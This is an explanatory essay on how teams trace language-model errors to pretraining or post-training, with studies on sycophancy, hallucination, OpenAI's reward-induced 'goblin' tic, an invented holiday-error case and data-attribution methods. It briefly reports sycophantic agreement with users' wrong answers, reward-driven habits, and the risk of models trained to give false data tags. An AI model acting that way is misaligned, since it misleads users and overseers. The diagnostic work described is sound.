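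If the base model makes the same mistake as often as the finished one, post-training probably didn't introduce it. Because a base model continues text rather than holding a conversation, the team has to rewrite each question as a sentence to complete, such as "Belgium's national day falls on", and should give the finished model the same sentences. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of why models agree with users' wrong answers, had to reword its prompts for this reason. Reading the "I" in "I believe the answer is..." as the user is a convention that comes from post-training.

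The result is often a matter of degree. That study found that the base model already had the mechanism, and that post-training strengthened the parts that carry the user's opinion. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), four of five base models changed their answers to follow a misleading cue only 0.2 to 4% as often as the finished versions did. But the base models' internal activity already contained a weak form of the same pattern, and post-training made it three to five times stronger. So if a base model doesn't show a fault that the finished version has, later training brought it out, though pretraining may have contributed. Post-training can also influence base models indirectly, through their pretraining data. The developers of Qwen2.5, for example, used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some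 of it.

*H-Neurons* (2025) suggests that hallucination in general originates in pretraining, because the neurons that predict it in finished models also predict it in their base models. A particular false fact can still come from later training, even if no document contains it.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. If the answer is right but the reasoning contains a false statement, training makes the false statement more likely too. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models this way, collected false statements from the rewarded reasoning, and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They put the questions to versions of the model saved during training and computed

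$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

Here $h$ is the false statement, $M_p$ is the last saved version before the model trained on it, and $M_T$ is the final version. The function $a$ is 1 if a version picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. The score is how much more often the model picks the false statement after being rewarded for it.

The average rise was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements the models made about questions outside the training set. Models learned a falsehood about equally strongly whether or not they retracted it later in the same reasoning. The effect is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But a team that searched the corpus for such a falsehood might find nothing and wrongly blame missing text. Testing several saved versions of a model would help the team avoid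 this mistake.

A team that can do its own fine-tuning can run a stronger test by training different base models on the same instruction datasets and checking whether the behaviour depends more on the base model or the dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. They trained each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate and can reach 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data.

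Both scores are low, so the pattern is weak. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the corpus may not explain their differences. The pattern did hold for Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike. The repeated runs were worth doing because some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another.

### Testing the rival causes

Once the team has ruled out the product and measured the fault, it can choose the cheapest test for each remaining cause.

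| Cause | Typical sign | Cheapest check | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fact | More errors on obscure topics, with answers that vary between attempts | Put the fact in the prompt, then count documents that state it | The model still fails with the fact in the prompt, or the corpus states the fact very often |
| False source | The same specific wrong answer every time | Search the corpus for the wrong answer in several wordings | Only the right answer turns up |
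| Mispaired text | A stock phrase unrelated to the input, like Whisper's sign-offs over silence | Listen to training clips whose transcripts contain the phrase | People say the phrase in those clips |
| Filtered-out group | Poor results for a dialect or topic that is common in the raw data | Compare the group's share of the text before and after filtering | The share hardly changes |
| Later training | The fault starts with one version or clusters in one product setting | Give the base model the same text to complete | The base model has the fault just as often |

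These results rule out a cause only for the error the team tested. A model can get one holiday wrong because of an outdated page and another because hardly anyone wrote about it. A search that finds no false source is the least conclusive result, since it can miss the same claim in other words.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a fault to its cause by measuring it separately in each product setting. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

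The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that the words were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

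times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it. A habit learned from a general trend on the internet should have been spread more evenly. Searching web text for goblins would have been no help, since fantasy novels and games provide any number of them.

The goblins could have come from the Nerdy instructions alone or from the training behind the personality. To find out, OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

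This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but other users were getting them too. OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, although the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The instructions alone can't explain that, so the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general style.

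Reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning examples could have spread the behaviour further. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also suspiciously common, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, stated twice, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex files on GitHub.

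The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, because the comparison kept the task the same and the habit grew during the training in question. Training a second model without that reward would have made the evidence even stronger. OpenAI's fix can't substitute for this test, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

### A support ticket with invented numbers

Everything in this example is invented, including the countries. A user in Velda, population 400,000, reports that a company's assistant gave 12 May as the date of Constitution Day. Velda moved the holiday to 3 October in 2015. The assistant uses an open model, so the team has the base model and can search the corpus.

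The team asks the model the question 20 times, and it answers "12 May" 17 times. Without the product's instructions, the model gives the same date 16 times, and the logs show no web search. The team can conclude that the fault recurs and comes from the model.

To find out whether Velda has a wider problem, the team writes 40 questions about its calendar, each on a different fact, and 40 matching questions about Marenia, a neighbour with 60 million people. It leaves out Constitution Day, because including a question the model is already known to get wrong would inflate Velda's error rate. The model gets 18 answers wrong for Velda (45%) and 6 for Marenia (15%).

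If the country made no difference, the 24 errors would fall at random among the 80 questions. The probability that either country would get at least 18 of them is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{24} \frac{\binom{24}{k}\binom{56}{40-k}}{\binom{80}{40}} \approx 0.007$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly $k$ errors fall on Velda's questions, and the 2 accounts for the equally likely case in which they fall on Marenia's. A gap this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand, so the team can treat the gap as real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 49 percentage points. The team also had a reason to test Velda in particular. This matters because if it had compared 30 separate pairs of countries and reported only the biggest gap, it would have had about an 18% chance of finding one this extreme by luck.

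The team then repeats Velda's 40 questions under other conditions.

| Condition (invented) | Wrong answers | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, in English | 18 | |
| Questions in Velda's own language | 19 | The language of the question isn't the main cause |
| Official calendar included in the prompt | 1 | The model understands the questions but can't recall the facts |
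| Base model completing sentences | 17, including 15 of the original 18 | Most of the errors came before post-training |

Next, the team uses infini-gram to count how often each country's name occurs near "public holiday". It finds 210 cases for Velda and 96,000 for Marenia, a ratio of 1 to 457. The ratio in the raw crawl is 1 to 430, so the filter removed only a slightly larger share of Velda's text than of Marenia's and isn't a good explanation for the shortage.

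Rarity now looks like a plausible explanation, but the two countries also differ in other ways. The team therefore chooses 20 documents as the dividing line, then counts the documents that cover each fact about Velda. The model gets 3 of the 18 better-covered facts wrong and 15 of the 22 less-covered facts. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven fewer than two times in a thousand. The team can conclude that errors are more common among rarer facts even within Velda, but not yet that rarity causes them, since the rarer facts may also be harder, for example because their dates change every year.

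For the original complaint, however, a text search finds 31 documents with the old date for Constitution Day, mostly copies of one travel page, and only 6 with the new date. The model probably learned this error from outdated pages. Of the 18 other wrong answers, only 4 appear in the corpus. The team searches for the other 14 in several date formats and finds none, but 9 of them are the dates of similar holidays in Marenia. Deleting the travel pages might fix the reported error, but it would fix few of the model's other errors about Velda's holidays.

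Finally, the team runs a small fine-tuning trial to see whether more text would help. The trial needs a control, because Gekhman and colleagues found that learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a drop of about 15 points in accuracy on known facts outside the training set.

The team randomly picks 11 of the 22 poorly covered facts and writes ten short texts about each. It trains three copies of the model on these texts and three more on the same amount of text about familiar facts from Marenia.

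| Model (invented, median of three runs) | Errors on 11 taught facts | Errors on 11 untaught facts | Accuracy on 200 facts it knew before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 8 | 7 | 100% |
| Trained on texts about Velda | 1 | 7 | 96% |
| Trained on texts about Marenia | 8 | 7 | 98% |

The team can conclude that the model can learn these facts from a little more text, but that the improvement doesn't extend to facts it wasn't taught. The added training may slightly weaken the model's other knowledge, which the team should measure before using the method in a product. The trial doesn't prove that missing text caused the original errors, because teaching the right answer could also overwrite a mistake the model had copied from its pretraining data.

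To prove that the travel pages caused the error about Constitution Day, the team would have to train a model without them. A small version of the test with invented people would take less compute. The team could fine-tune a model on 31 texts that give one date for a made-up holiday and 6 that give another, though fine-tuning might work differently from the original pretraining.

### How strong is the finding?

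In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues distinguish five questions about the link between data and behaviour. The questions were meant for developers choosing training data, but are just as useful for grading the answer to a support ticket.

| Question (Matlin and colleagues) | Goblins | Invented holiday ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | A reward, and perhaps fine-tuning examples | Candidate pages, but no estimate of their influence |
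| What might explain the contribution? | The reward favoured playful creature metaphors | Outdated pages for one date, sparse coverage for most others |
| Does the explanation predict new cases? | No separate test | Not yet tested |
| Does changing the data help? | OpenAI made several changes at once | Adding text helps, and removal is untested |
| How does the data shape the model's internal computation? | Unknown | Unknown |

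A team doesn't have to answer the questions in order. It can find a change that works without knowing what happens inside the model, but the change's success doesn't confirm the team's reason for trying it. Evidence about one kind of change also doesn't carry over to another. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the mixture of data. The holiday trial added text, so it provides little evidence about what deleting the travel pages would do.

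The team could answer the third question with little work by testing another small country. It would count the documents covering each fact and write down which facts it expects the model to get wrong before questioning the model. If the model got 16 of 25 poorly covered facts wrong and 2 of 15 others, the link between rarity and errors would hold beyond Velda, but this still wouldn't prove that rarity causes the errors.

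Matlin and colleagues use the toxicity experiments by Coalson and colleagues as a real example. The token penalties worked, which is evidence on the fourth question. But the tests with larger models reused tokens selected from the same corpus, so they don't show that the same kind of token would matter in a different corpus.

### Without access to the corpus

Most companies that use a commercial model can't search its training data, and many can't get the base model. They can still reproduce the fault, compare groups and put the missing fact in the prompt. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* suggests that open corpora can partly stand in for the model's own training data. Most pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, so they probably share a lot of text.

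*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made much more of this text searchable. Its compressed index takes up 44% as much space as the original text, about 7% of what an ordinary suffix array needs. The index covered 46 terabytes of text and could count a short phrase in at most 0.4 seconds. According to its documentation, the public version now covers seven monthly crawls from January to July 2025, along with the Pile and DCLM. Searches are case-sensitive and can't look for two phrases near each other, so a team has to guess the exact wording.

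The team can use raw crawls and DCLM, a filtered corpus, to check roughly whether filtering removed text about some groups. It can compare the ratio of Velda's mentions to Marenia's in each. The comparison is imperfect because the pages come from different years, and a commercial developer may use a different filter.

A count of publications or pages can also indicate how rare a topic is. Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue, and fitted the formula

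$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, $S$ is the number of works, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. The formula explained 60% of the variation in how accurately 16 models recalled references, and 74 to 94% within single model families. Still, a topic with more publications has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each fact, and the count can't separate the two.

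*CPopQA* (2023) measured the popularity of holidays by Google search volume and the length of their Wikipedia articles. Search volume is the weaker proxy for how often a holiday appears in a corpus, because it measures what people look up rather than what they write.

None of these counts can show that a particular page was in a private corpus. If an outdated date appears on dozens of pages in several open corpora, a commercial model probably saw some of them. The team learns much less if the date appears on none, since the developer may have bought or collected other text.

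Influence methods can sometimes work without the original model, but they still need its training data. This would suit a company that fine-tuned a commercial model on its own documents. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained substitute models on a target model's training data and used them to calculate influence scores. They then retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data and compared the real effects with the predicted ones.

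| Target | Model used for the scores (Zhang, Deng and colleagues) | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, about two thirds the size | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 design with 3% of the parameters | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18, which has a different structure | 0.099 |

A substitute with a similar design did nearly as well as the real model, while one with a different design did much worse. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs made little difference. So a team that can see a commercial model's outputs but doesn't know its design has little information to help it build a good substitute.

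Matching the real model is also a weak standard for text, where the real model's correlation was only 0.169. In another test, GPT-2 gave slightly better scores before fine-tuning on the data (0.182) than after (0.161). This casts doubt on how much the scores depend on what the fine-tuned model had learned. Zhang, Deng and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that teams could use untrained models to save computing power.

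### What developers can record in advance

Developers could make many of these investigations much shorter by keeping better records. For every document, they could store its source, its date and the filter that removed it, if any. Saved versions of the model would let a team see when a false answer became more likely. OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing outputs and scores from training, so those are worth keeping too. Matlin and colleagues recommend recording each hypothesis and its outcome, including failures.

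Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, go further and train the model to name the dataset behind its answer. They give every dataset a tag and show the model each training example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. The other has a special debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{std}} + \beta L_{\text{debug}}$$

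where the two terms are the losses on the ordinary and debugging forms, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second. Developers who add the marker to a question then get a tag with the answer, while ordinary users see only the answer.

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on four datasets, then trained them on a fifth with reinforcement learning. The models' built-in tags identified the right dataset for about 96% of new questions from these datasets. A separate classifier with a billion parameters was more accurate, at about 98%, while BM25 was right 57 to 58% of the time. The tags had a clearer advantage when the answer was a single letter, which gave outside methods almost nothing to compare.

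A model trained this way can also refuse to answer from a chosen dataset. When Mo and colleagues named a dataset to block, the models refused nearly all questions from it and almost none from the others. A developer could use this as a temporary fix while investigating.

The test doesn't show that the tags identify where a model learned something. The datasets include medical questions, invented authors and hazardous science, so a model could often pick the right tag from the topic alone. The test questions were also new, which means the tag identifies a dataset with similar questions, whether or not that dataset taught the model the answer. A harder test would use two datasets on the same topic, such as an official calendar and an outdated travel guide, and check whether the tag for a wrong date pointed to the guide.

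Nobody can add the tags to a finished model. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with the millions of overlapping sources in a pretraining corpus, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.
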